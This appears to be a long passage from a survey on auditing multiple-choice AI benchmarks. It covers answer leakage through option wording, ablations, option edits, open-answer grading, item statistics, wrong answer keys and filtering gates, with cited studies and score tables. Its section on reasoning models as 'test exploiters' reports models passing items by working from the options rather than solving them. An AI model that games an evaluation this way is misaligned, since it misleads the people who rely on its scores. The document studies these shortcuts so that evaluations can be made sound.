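In one of Wei and colleagues' items, a car drives past a microphone and the solver must work out its speed. This requires hearing the engine's pitch as the car approaches and as it leaves, knowing the Doppler formula, and applying it. The model first gets the recording and the question. In a second run it also gets the formula, and in a third run the two frequencies as well. Wei and colleagues label the failure as missing knowledge if the model first succeeds in the second run, failed perception if it first succeeds in the third, and failed application if it never succeeds. A separate run keeps the formula but removes the recording.

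They tried this on 201 four-option items with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recording and question | 29.3% |
| The same, with the rule | 31.3% |
| The same, with the rule and the observations | 98.5% |
| Question and rule, no recording | 23.9% |

The jump from 31.3% to 98.5% shows that the model could answer nearly all of these items once it had a written description of the audio. The labels for individual items are less reliable. With 201 items, 29.3% is only about 1.4 standard errors above chance, so most of the 59 items labeled "capable" may be lucky guesses. A model that made a new random guess in each run would be labeled "capable" on 25% of items and "missing knowledge" on another 19%.

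The observations may also give away too much. Wei and colleagues found that some descriptions in earlier versions named the answer outright, which left nothing to work out. They also warn that a correct answer doesn't prove a sound chain of reasoning.

For the catalyst item, the equivalent would be to put the table of yields in the prompt. If a model that had failed the item then chose option C, it probably had trouble reading the chart, provided it couldn't pick C from the wording alone.

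### The catalyst item, curve by curve

The catalyst item has two supporting facts, the curve for R and the curve for Q. An auditor can erase one curve at a time, leaving the axes, the legend and the other curves unchanged.

| Erased curve | What a solver can still work out |
|---|---|
| R | Option C states R's yields at both ends. A straight line between them meets the curve for Q at 65 °C, just as the option says. |
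| Q | R falls, which rules out A and B. S stays far below R, which rules out D. |
| P | R falls and Q crosses it, so the answer is C. |
| S | The same. |

The item fails on both supporting facts because a careful solver still arrives at C when either curve is missing. It therefore meets the disconnected-reasoning condition. The first row shows a risk specific to detailed keys, since option C contains the readings that the auditor erased.

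Shortening option C to "It falls steeply, and Q overtakes it" fixes half of this problem. With R erased, the remaining three curves are compatible with all four options, so the solver can rely only on general knowledge. For example, R could be a nearly level line between 22% and 30% that S overtakes. But with Q erased, C is still the only option that fits, so solving the shortened item requires R but not Q.

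P and S serve as a control. No step depends on them, so erasing them shouldn't change a model's score. If it does, the odd look of the edited chart is affecting the model, and the auditor should expect some of the same effect when R or Q is erased.

The earlier two-step question, about the yield at 80 °C of the catalyst that overtakes R, does have a bridge. Suppose its options are 72%, 54%, 42% and 30%, the final yields of the four catalysts. If the auditor erases R, a solver can guess that an overtaking curve ends high and choose the highest value. This is a weakness in the question because the same guess works on the full chart. If the auditor erases Q instead, the solver can match 54%, 42% and 30% to the visible curves and choose 72% because it is left over. Guo and colleagues describe a similar process of elimination in HotpotQA, where a model infers that a paragraph it hasn't read must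 be the relevant one because none of the others is. This second result is less damaging, since erasing the curve helped create the clue and a solver must still read the other three curves to use it.

### Needing every piece is not enough

If a model can answer just as well without the evidence for a step, an examiner can't use its correct answers to judge whether it can carry out that step. A multi-step question must therefore be impossible to answer reliably without every piece of evidence. Whether a question meets this requirement depends on the solver. A solver who already knows a fact doesn't need the passage that states it, so the question doesn't test whether that solver can read the passage.

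Even if an item can't be solved without both curves, a solver may not need the intended reasoning. For example, the question may ask for the temperature at which curves R and Q cross. A solver can find the crossing by eye and look straight down to the axis, without reading any yields or comparing numbers. Erasing either curve would defeat both this shortcut and the intended method. Trivedi and colleagues make the same reservation about their sufficiency test, which encourages a model to combine the facts but can't show that it combines them meaningfully. An explanation that mentions both curves doesn't settle the matter either, because models can fluently describe images they never received.

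The test can mislead badly on the ranking variant, whose key, "Q, R, P, S", matches the order of the legend. Suppose the distractors swap neighbouring letters, as before, and the auditor erases one curve at a time together with its legend entry. A solver who only copies the legend then has three letters instead of four. Three of the options fit those letters if R or P is gone, and two fit if Q or S is gone. If the solver guesses among the options that fit, its score drops from 100% with the full chart to an average of 42%. The auditor concludes that the item needs all four curves, although the solver looked at none of them. If the auditor erases the curves but leaves the legend whole, the score stays at 100%.

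## Changing one cue, or removing the options

Hiding the chart or erasing a curve gives a model an item that no real test would contain. A high score then shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that can see the whole item may not use it. A matched edit tests more directly whether the model uses the shortcut. The auditor keeps the stem, the figure and the correct answer, changes one suspected cue, and runs the same model on both versions. If accuracy falls, the cue was probably affecting answers even though the model had all the proper evidence.

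### From a suspected cue to a tested one

Wang and colleagues made several sets of such edits in their audit of 7,706 items from six sets of medical image questions. They first hid parts of the items. The scores below are averages over 13 open-model configurations, with a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes counted separately. Guessing would score about 22%.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
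|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Without the images, the models kept nearly four fifths of their margin over chance. But this doesn't show which cues they used.

Wang and colleagues therefore grade the evidence for a cue at four levels. A screened candidate is a cue that a rule or a model has flagged. It becomes ablation-supported if models can still answer the item with part of the input hidden, and repair-supported if removing the cue changes their answers. It is expert-validated if medical reviewers agree that the edit weakened the cue and left a sound item.

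A model can mention a cue without needing it. In 200 items, the researchers erased arrows, circles and other marks that pointed to the relevant part of a medical image. Two of Google's MedGemma medical models had referred to the marks in about 41% of their explanations, yet their average accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell by 3.55 points.

### Three kinds of edit to the options

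In the main experiments, GPT-5.4 changed the wording of the options. In 306 items whose correct answer was the longest option, it lengthened one or two distractors. In 101 items, it replaced or softened absolute words that made distractors easy to reject. In another 101, where only the correct answer had a certain kind of phrase, such as a location, a direction or a threshold, it gave distractors a similar form or reworded the correct answer. The researchers ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the whole item visible.

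| Model | Length gap | Absolute wording | Spatial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −6.3 | −3.7 | −2.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | −9.3 | −3.2 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | −10.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 |
| Average of all 17 | −6.58 | −3.50 | −4.77 |

All three average changes are clearly below zero, but none of GPT-5.4's changes is. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the table, may depend little on these cues, or the effect may be too small to detect with a few hundred items.

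The drops apply only to items that had the cue. The correct answer was the longest option, without a tie, in 21.6% of the items the researchers screened for length. Even if accuracy on all of those items fell by 6.58 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.4 points. Length therefore explains very little of the 54% that models scored without images.

### Where the lost answers went

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the edits made the items harder overall. In that case, wrong answers should spread over all the distractors. Wang and colleagues checked this by counting which options the models chose. After the length edits, models instead chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often.

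They also ran the edit in reverse, shortening only the correct answer and showing the models just the options. The models chose that answer 6.79 points less often. In the 21 items whose text the rewrite left unchanged, the rate fell by only 0.27 points, which is within the noise, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

There is less evidence for spatial wording, because only 46 of the 101 edits changed distractors alone. In those, the edited distractors gained 2.63 points and the others lost 0.69. Some edited distractors had also become the longest option, but excluding those items made little difference.

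These checks still can't separate the effect of a cue from that of plausibility. Models may choose a longer distractor because it is long or because it now reads like a more careful answer. The problem is worse for absolute words, since "never" is part of what an option claims. Changing "the drug never causes a rash" to "the drug rarely causes a rash" removes the cue but also brings the statement much closer to being true. The editor was instructed to decline such changes, and medical experts reviewed a sample of 150 edits, 50 of each kind. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. In their view, 91 edits reduced the cue, 57 partly reduced it and two did not. They did not review most of the edits behind the averages.

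### A length edit on the catalyst item

To remove the length cue from the catalyst item, an editor can leave option C alone and pad the distractors:

- A. It rises steadily over the full range of temperatures shown, and S is the catalyst that overtakes it.
- B. It stays constant over the full range of temperatures shown, and P is the catalyst that overtakes it.
- C. It falls from about 78% to about 54% as heat deactivates the catalyst, and Q overtakes it near 65 °C.
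- D. It falls slightly over the full range of temperatures shown, and S is the catalyst that overtakes it.

Each option now has 101 characters, so always choosing the longest one earns a quarter of a mark on average instead of a full mark. The distractors are still wrong for the same reasons, and option C is still the only one with numbers or a cause, so if a model's accuracy falls across a few hundred such pairs, length is the most likely reason. Separate edits could test the effects of the numbers and the cause.

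Wang and colleagues' length edit reversed the cue, because it had to make at least one distractor five or more characters longer than the correct answer. Someone who always picks the longest of four options would fall from 100% to 0%, but only to 25% if the options were equally long. For that solver, a quarter of the drop comes from the new false cue. The 6.58 points may therefore overstate how much the original cue helped.

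Padding can also introduce a new cue. If an editor adds "over the full range of temperatures shown" to distractors throughout a benchmark, a model trained on the edited items will soon learn that the phrase marks a wrong answer.

### The 1,000-item subset

Wang and colleagues also filtered and edited items from three of the six sources to build a smaller benchmark, MedQA-MM, which contains 1,000 of the 4,432 candidate items. Models score 5.21% on it without the images and 12.33% when given only the options.

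Both scores are well below chance, which is at least 20% for the source datasets, so they reflect how the researchers selected the items. The selection removed items that models guessed correctly by luck as well as items that leaked the answer. The scores don't show that the remaining items are free of shortcuts, and the researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

The items are also very hard. Models average 26.59% with everything visible, slightly less than the 28.47% they score with the question hidden. Flaws in the items may account for part of the difficulty. A panel of medical experts classified 70 errors and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the item or its data. Filtering tends to leave such problems in.

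### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

A larger edit removes the correct answer. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaces one randomly chosen option in each item with "None of the above", which is correct only if the deleted option was. When the correct answer has been deleted, a solver who picks the most attractive remaining option will fail, while one who has worked out the answer should notice that it is missing.

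Across 18 open models, average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. On three versions of MMLU, the drop averaged about 5 points whether or not the models reasoned before answering.

The edit works only if every distractor is false. If a question asks for the best treatment and that option is removed, the second-best becomes the right answer and "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions and left them unchanged. They made up about a fifth of MMLU. The edit would work on the catalyst item because options A, B and D all contradict the chart.

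*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined items that four open models answered correctly when the correct answer was among the options and incorrectly when it was missing. In 47% to 64% of the new answers, the model's choice didn't follow from its own written reasoning, compared with 12% to 22% of the original answers. In one case, a model concluded that the answer was "forest", didn't find it among the options and chose "home".

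Such failures show that models handle the format badly, but not necessarily that they guessed the original answer. Some models may avoid "none of the above", as people often do. Others choose it too often. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) made this option correct in a quarter of four-option items and then hid the questions. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the item as a trick question, while other models chose it 30% of the time. With the question visible, one version of DeepSeek R1 chose it in 58% of the cases where it was correct.

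### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

In their main experiment, Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, comparing scores on the same questions with and without options. They kept only questions that made sense without the options and had answers a program could grade, mostly numbers, formulas and short phrases.

Some of the gap between the two scores is luck, because a model can guess when it has options. The researchers subtract this. If a model scores F without options and M with k options, its exploitation is

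E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k].

The bracketed term is the score of a model that solves what it can without the options and guesses at random on the rest. For example, a model that answers 60% of open questions should score 70% with four options. If it scores 85%, its exploitation is 15 points.

Nearly every model beat this baseline. Before the correction for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them. The gap was usually largest for reasoning models, but OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, so its gap was at most 23 points.

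A reasoning model that answers a question correctly with the options and wrongly without them may still have worked out an answer, made a small slip and picked the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of such cases. Models can also test each option in the question or rule options out. For example, someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to check four proposed solutions.

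The timing of the options matters too. In another condition, the model first reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to choose a letter immediately. Scores stayed close to those on open questions, so multiple choice remained a reasonable substitute for them when models couldn't reason about the options. Most reasoning models can't take this test because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Qwen3 models can, because users can switch their reasoning off. These models gained more from reasoning with the options in view than any non-reasoning model did.

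For the catalyst item, an auditor would show the model the chart and the stem, let it write its answer, and only then reveal the four options. A model that had written "R falls and Q overtakes it" could choose C immediately, while one that had misread the chart would have little chance to work backwards from C's numbers.

The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model picks is also often misleading about the mistake it made. A model that chooses "R, Q, P, S" in the ranking variant may not have read the wrong end of the chart, even though the distractor was designed to catch that error.

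### Matching a free answer to a reference

Open questions need a grader that can recognise a right answer in different words. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the grader. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and doesn't have to solve the problem itself, only decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

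They first tried this on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, because a program can check those answers reliably. The model tested was Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on which answers were right. Agreement is measured by Scott's π, which corrects for chance in much the same way as Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
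| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the reference answer graded far better than a huge one without it. Most multiple-choice errors were passes on problems that the tested model couldn't solve unaided. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often differed on which problems it had solved. These figures come from one small model that failed about half the problems, which left a lot of room for lucky choices. A stronger model would make fewer lucky choices.

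Chandak and colleagues graded ordinary-language answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by hand. Recent models' grades agreed with the human grades about as well as the human grades agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached 60%. Some rankings also changed. Matching didn't cost more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

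The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They also had to discard more than half of the questions, because many made no sense without their options or had several right answers. The questions that remained came disproportionately from science and mathematics.

### Rewriting the question

Liu and colleagues ran into the same obstacle. By their count, only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU's validation questions can do without options. "Which of the following statements is true?" obviously can't. Their system, ReVeL, rewrites questions instead of discarding them. A language model sorts each one into one of four types:

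| Type | What the rewritten question asks for | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | A number in stated units | Program |
| Keyword | A name or term, with accepted variants listed | Program |
| Open answer | A short factual phrase or sentence | Language model |
| Per option | True or false for every original option | Program |

Across four benchmarks, 70% to 96% of the questions ended up in a type that a program can grade. On a sample of 600 responses, ReVeL's grading was 98.5% accurate, compared with 97.3% for a language model that graded every response.

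Scores fell sharply on the rewritten questions. GPT-5's fell from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU and from 84.6% to 67.6% on MMLU-Pro. Liu and colleagues call such differences score inflation, but they have several causes. When Liu and colleagues checked MMMU responses, they found that ReVeL had rejected 6.8% of correct answers and accepted 1.3% of wrong ones. If those rates hold for GPT-5, its true score on the rewritten MMMU questions is about 63%. A model that could answer 63% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would score about 72%. Grading errors and lucky guesses could therefore explain roughly 13 of the 20 points lost on MMMU.

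The rewritten questions also differ in difficulty. In the per-option type, a model must judge every statement correctly, so random answers to four statements succeed one time in 16, compared with one in four for the original question. Half of the questions in EMMA, a physics and chemistry benchmark, became this type, and one small model's score on the benchmark fell from 28.9% to 4.7%. Models also tend to accept too many statements when they can't compare them.

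Other rewrites make a question easier. One original stem reads "Goya created this work while", and its options include studying in Rome and living in exile. The rewrite asks what professional position he held, which rules out both of those options.

Options can also affect what a model learns in training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 multiple-choice items using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This apparently made the model better at choosing among options but worse at answering without them. Its score on MMMU questions with options rose from 51.6% to 56.4%, while its score on the open versions fell from 21.4% to 17.1%.

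### What open questions leave in place

Removing the options eliminates clues in the options, but not those in the question. When no image was shown in Wang and colleagues' audit, adding the question text to the options raised the average score by 24 points. Much of that gain presumably came from medical knowledge, which a model could also use to answer without the options.

In one example, the researchers added a sentence to the stem of a question about a liver condition, saying that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini, working without the image, switched from the correct parasitic disease to an amoebic abscess, which it associated with Spanish speakers. The researchers chose this example because the effect was so clear. Removing or neutralising social details in 302 real items changed average accuracy by no more than about 1.3 points in any model family.

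Removing the options only partly improves the catalyst question. A solver without the chart can still guess that R's yield falls, though the stem gives no hint that Q overtakes it. The reference answer also needs to drop the phrase "as heat deactivates the catalyst". The chart doesn't show that cause, so a strict matcher may reject a solver who read the chart correctly but didn't mention it.

Removing the options doesn't help in the ranking variant, because a solver who copies the legend from top to bottom still writes "Q, R, P, S", which matches the reference answer.

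## Comparing answers across models and experts

The tests described so far assume that the answer key is right. An ordinary evaluation already records which models answered which items correctly, and auditors can use that record to check the key, at least roughly. Odd patterns in the record sometimes point to shortcuts, but they are more useful for finding wrong keys and ambiguous items.

### Difficulty and discrimination

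An item's difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so, confusingly, a higher figure means an easier item. Its discrimination is the correlation between answering it correctly and scoring well on the rest of the test. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation,

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)).

M₁ is the average score on the rest of the test among models that got the item right, and M₀ is the average among those that got it wrong. s is the standard deviation of all these scores, and p is the item's difficulty.

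Suppose six models have answered 20 sound items about various charts, and an auditor adds four about the catalyst chart. The first is the two-step question about the yield at 80 °C of the catalyst that overtakes R. The second asks for R's yield at 80 °C, which is 54%, but its answer key wrongly lists 72%. The other two are the ranking variant and the original item. An answer scores 1 if it matches the key.

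| Model | Score on the 20 items | Two-step | Wrong key | Ranking | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difficulty | | 67% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Discrimination | | 0.65 | −0.49 | undefined | 0.82 |

The four models that answer the two-step question correctly average 14 on the other items, and the two that miss it average 8. The standard deviation of the six scores is 4.32, so the point-biserial correlation is r = 6/4.32 × 0.471 = 0.65. The item with the wrong key has negative discrimination because the best chart readers answer 54% and are marked wrong.

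Discrimination is much worse at finding shortcuts. Every model gets the ranking variant right, perhaps by copying the legend, so their results don't differ and the formula has nothing to compare. The original item has the highest discrimination even though a solver can answer it without the chart, possibly because strong models know more about catalysts. If most of the other 20 items were guessable too, an item that required the chart might look anomalous, because discrimination measures only how well an item agrees with the rest of the test.

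Six models are also far too few to estimate an item's correlation with the rest of the test. Even if the two were unrelated, the correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n models, which is 0.45 for six models and 0.11 for 80.

Item response theory describes the same data with a curve for each item. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). Here a higher b does mean a harder item. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A common extension lets the curve's steepness, called the item's discrimination, vary between items.

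*DatBench* (2026), a cleaned collection of 33 image benchmarks from the company DatologyAI, avoids these models because a stable fit typically needs results from hundreds of diverse systems. It uses point-biserial correlations from 27 systems, and ranks items with negative correlations last when selecting a smaller test.

### Fantastic Bugs

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarising a model's performance in one average score. If that average contains all the information about ability in the model's answers, then the answers follow the Rasch model, and models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right. An item is therefore suspect if its results correlate negatively with results on the other items.

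Their main measure is the tetrachoric correlation. It treats an answer as right when a hidden continuous score reaches a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores on two items correlate. They averaged each item's correlations with all the other items, then flagged the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine text benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native Thai speaker for a set of Thai exams.

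In the best of nine results, 84% of the flagged items in a benchmark had real faults. For comparison, about 30% of the first 100 items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty by the same broad standard, so a reviewer picking items at random would also have found many. Nearly all of the faults in those 100 items were in the grading software, which in one case accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

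Other flagged items had clearly wrong answer keys. For example, the key to a question about which of four terms is not a classic security property is "availability" instead of "correctness". Such errors matter most when models score close to 100%, because a few bad items can then determine their ranking. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second.

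They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They also warn that a sound item can look faulty if it tests a different ability from the other items. A benchmark that mixes chemistry recall with chart reading could easily contain such items.

### The re-audit of MMStar

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) needed only three models, because it compared results with and without the image. The models were InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano, all fairly small. The paper audited the 1,500 four-option questions in MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

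On 303 items (20.2%), the same number of models were right with and without the image. Many such ties would occur by chance. For example, if a single model is right on 60% of items with the image and on a random 25% without it, the two results match on 45% of items, with 15% right both times and 30% wrong both times.

To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the data to create a baseline, called a permutation null. They gave each item the no-image results of another item, moving all three models' results together. This preserved each model's overall score and the models' tendency to succeed or fail on the same items, but broke the link between an item's two sets of results. Over 999 shuffles, the share of ties averaged 17.0%. No shuffle reached the observed 20.2%, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. The observed share exceeds the shuffled average by 3.2 points, or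 about 48 items.

Even this excess doesn't show how many items are leaky. On 164 of the 303 items, all three models were wrong both with and without the image. On only 26 were all three right both times. On the other 113, one or two models were right with the image and one or two without it, but not necessarily the same ones.

The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), and there was none in coarse perception, which covers what an image shows overall. Degtiarev and colleagues suggest that models may be using knowledge instead of the image in the first two subjects, but say that confirming this would require reviewing the items. Hard problems could produce the same pattern, because an item that the models fail with or without the image counts as a tie, and shuffling breaks up these pairs of failures just as it breaks up pairs of successes.

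Refusals also complicate the result. Without the image, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the items, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Leaving gpt-5-nano out raised the excess to 7.7 points. An excess is therefore well supported, but its size depends a lot on which models are included.

The audit also looked for wrong answer keys. On 134 items, all the readable answers given with the image were the same option, and it wasn't the key. These items were most common in the two perception categories, at 11.6% and 14.4%. For 17 of the 134, only two models had given a readable answer. An earlier version of the software had found only 12 such items, because it filled in unreadable answers with the key.

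### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If three people independently choose the same option against the answer key, there is good reason to doubt the key. Models are much less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. When two models in the MMStar audit were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling. A fairer baseline is 33%, since a four-option item has only three wrong options, but the observed rate is still about twice that.

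*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak models with strong ones doesn't make their votes on an answer more independent.

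Some of this agreement comes from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they count as making the same error. These rates therefore overstate how often models make the same real mistake, especially for accurate models, which make few other errors.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models matched the answer key on 84.3% of items, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Replacing keys with the majority's answer would probably have made many correct keys wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a re-annotation of the image benchmark ImageNet, adds that defining label quality by model agreement may build the biases of current models into the test.

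Agreement against the key is still a good way to decide which items to check first. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, where people had rechecked the labels. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label.

The yield can be much lower on a small exam. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the 73 questions in the exams had wrong answer keys. The other questions it checked were hard, or depended on an image or another question.

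*DatBench* used GPT-5.2 for this check, giving it the reference answers and the items that all 27 models had failed. *DatBench* then removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 17.2% of ChartQA Pro, a set of chart questions, as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or illegible. The 27 models had at most 10 billion parameters, so many of the items they failed may have been hard rather than faulty. *DatBench* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 may mistake valid specialist reasoning for a fault, but accepts losing some good items because it has enough others.

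### How often keys are wrong

Estimates of error rates vary partly because reviewers count different things. The table gives figures from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024); *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke in images; *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard expert questions; and *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), for which a company re-annotated the long-video benchmark LVBench.

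| Benchmark | What the figure counts | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Errors of any kind, estimated | 6.5% |
| SAFIRE | Annotation errors in 2,800 audited items | 12.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert disagreement, estimated | 15.4% |
| LVBench | Correct answer changed or reworded | 20.5% |

Of the 313 changed answers in LVBench, 94 moved to another existing option, which is 6.1% of the items. The other 219 had their text rewritten, so the LVBench figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the keys pointed to the wrong option. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% against the published keys, which would hardly be possible if 20.5% of them were wrong, and 84.9% against the corrected ones. Its score without the video rose from 40.7% to 41.8%, so wrong keys had not caused the leakage.

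Many more questions fail under a stricter standard. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. A question could fail because its answer key was wrong, because it was ambiguous, or because the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle it, so the 1,832 questions not approved as released didn't necessarily all have wrong keys. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version.

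### What expert review must ask

For each item, a reviewer has to decide whether the key is right, whether it is the only right option, and whether the figure is needed.

Reviewers can check the answer key most reliably if they answer before seeing it, because a reviewer who starts from the key may find reasons to accept it. The LVBench annotators wrote a free-form answer and noted where in the video the evidence was before they saw the published key. For a chart question, reviewers would note the curves and values they used, which would also show whether the question needs all its steps.

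An item with a correct key is still faulty if another option is also correct. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks*, distinguish this fault from items where the key is wrong but another option is correct, and from items where no option is correct. Reviewers therefore have to judge every distractor. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark of British public health guidance, notes that whether a tempting distractor is as valid as the key is partly a matter of opinion. Its reviewers worked on 150 items in pairs and settled their differences together, then divided the other 650 among themselves.

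Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that an item needs its figure unless they tested that directly. The three biologists who reviewed OmniVCBench worked independently and agreed on 93% of the 7,923 candidates, but GPT-5.6 Sol still beat chance without the figures on the items that Li and colleagues kept. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark combining text, images and sound, does ask its reviewers to check this, and they must reject an item if the other inputs already settle the answer.

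Reviewers who have seen the figure can't easily judge whether a question is answerable without it, because the right answer then seems obvious. It is better to have them answer from the stem and options before showing them the figure. Few benchmark builders do this. The reviewers in *Information Density Principle* judged whether an item had enough information without its image or text, but their opinions are weaker evidence than scores from people who tried to answer that way. The VQA project collected such scores in 2015 from people who couldn't see the image.

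Human scores near chance wouldn't rule out patterns that only a trained model would find, but comparing people's answers can help explain a leak. If chemists and non-chemists both choose option C of the catalyst item without the chart, its wording probably gives it away. If only the chemists do, they are probably using what they know about catalysts.

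## Repairing items and generating better ones

The simplest way to repair a guessable benchmark is to delete the items that a model can answer with the question hidden. The most informative test of this repair is in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a study of the Ukrainian judges' exam, because it retested the remaining items on models that had not been used to select them.

### A gate built with one model

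Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published the exam's 11,990 four-option items in July 2024, with the official answers. One item is about what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who remembers the civil code's wording can choose between those two without seeing the question.

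A gate is an automatic check that rejects an item when a model solves it with part of the input hidden. Here, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times from the options alone, which were shuffled each time. The gate rejected any item that Haiku got right at least five times. A model that guesses would do this on 2.7% of items, so the gate discards few sound items by chance, whereas B-Clean can discard more than half. Haiku got 1,419 items right all eight times, while guessing would produce fewer than one such item. The gate kept 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank.

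With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the kept items and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The table subtracts the score each model would get just from favoring certain answer positions.

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 points |
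| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the gate) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 points |

(The excesses come from unrounded scores.) Thirteen other models had an excess of at most 1.6 points.

The gate did find leaky items. On a sample of 200 rejected items, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%, and ten of the other eleven models scored over 50%. GPT-5.6 would probably have scored about 60% on the whole bank, based on its scores on the kept and rejected items, weighted by the size of each group. Deleting a third of the items therefore lowered its score by only about 9 points, compared with 18 for Haiku.

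Haiku scored below chance because the gate removed items that Haiku repeatedly answered correctly and kept those it repeatedly got wrong. Haiku never chose the key on 3,517 items, about three times as many as guessing predicts, so it evidently favored a distractor on many of them. Other models favor some of the same distractors. Ten of the twelve models in the first round chose the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of the kept items, compared with the 25% expected from independent choices. A gated benchmark can therefore disadvantage models that resemble the gate model.

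These results come from one bank and one gating model, so they don't prove that every gate fails against stronger models. The study recommends, but did not test, gating with several models from different vendors and accepting that fewer items will pass. If four models guessed independently under the same rule, the gate would reject about 10% of sound items by luck, which seems acceptable. But a later model may still find cues that all four missed.

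### Whether the models remembered the exam

The stronger models may have seen the published bank in training. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the bank appeared, had an excess of only 1.2 points. But it is a weaker model, so this comparison can't separate the effects of memory and ability.

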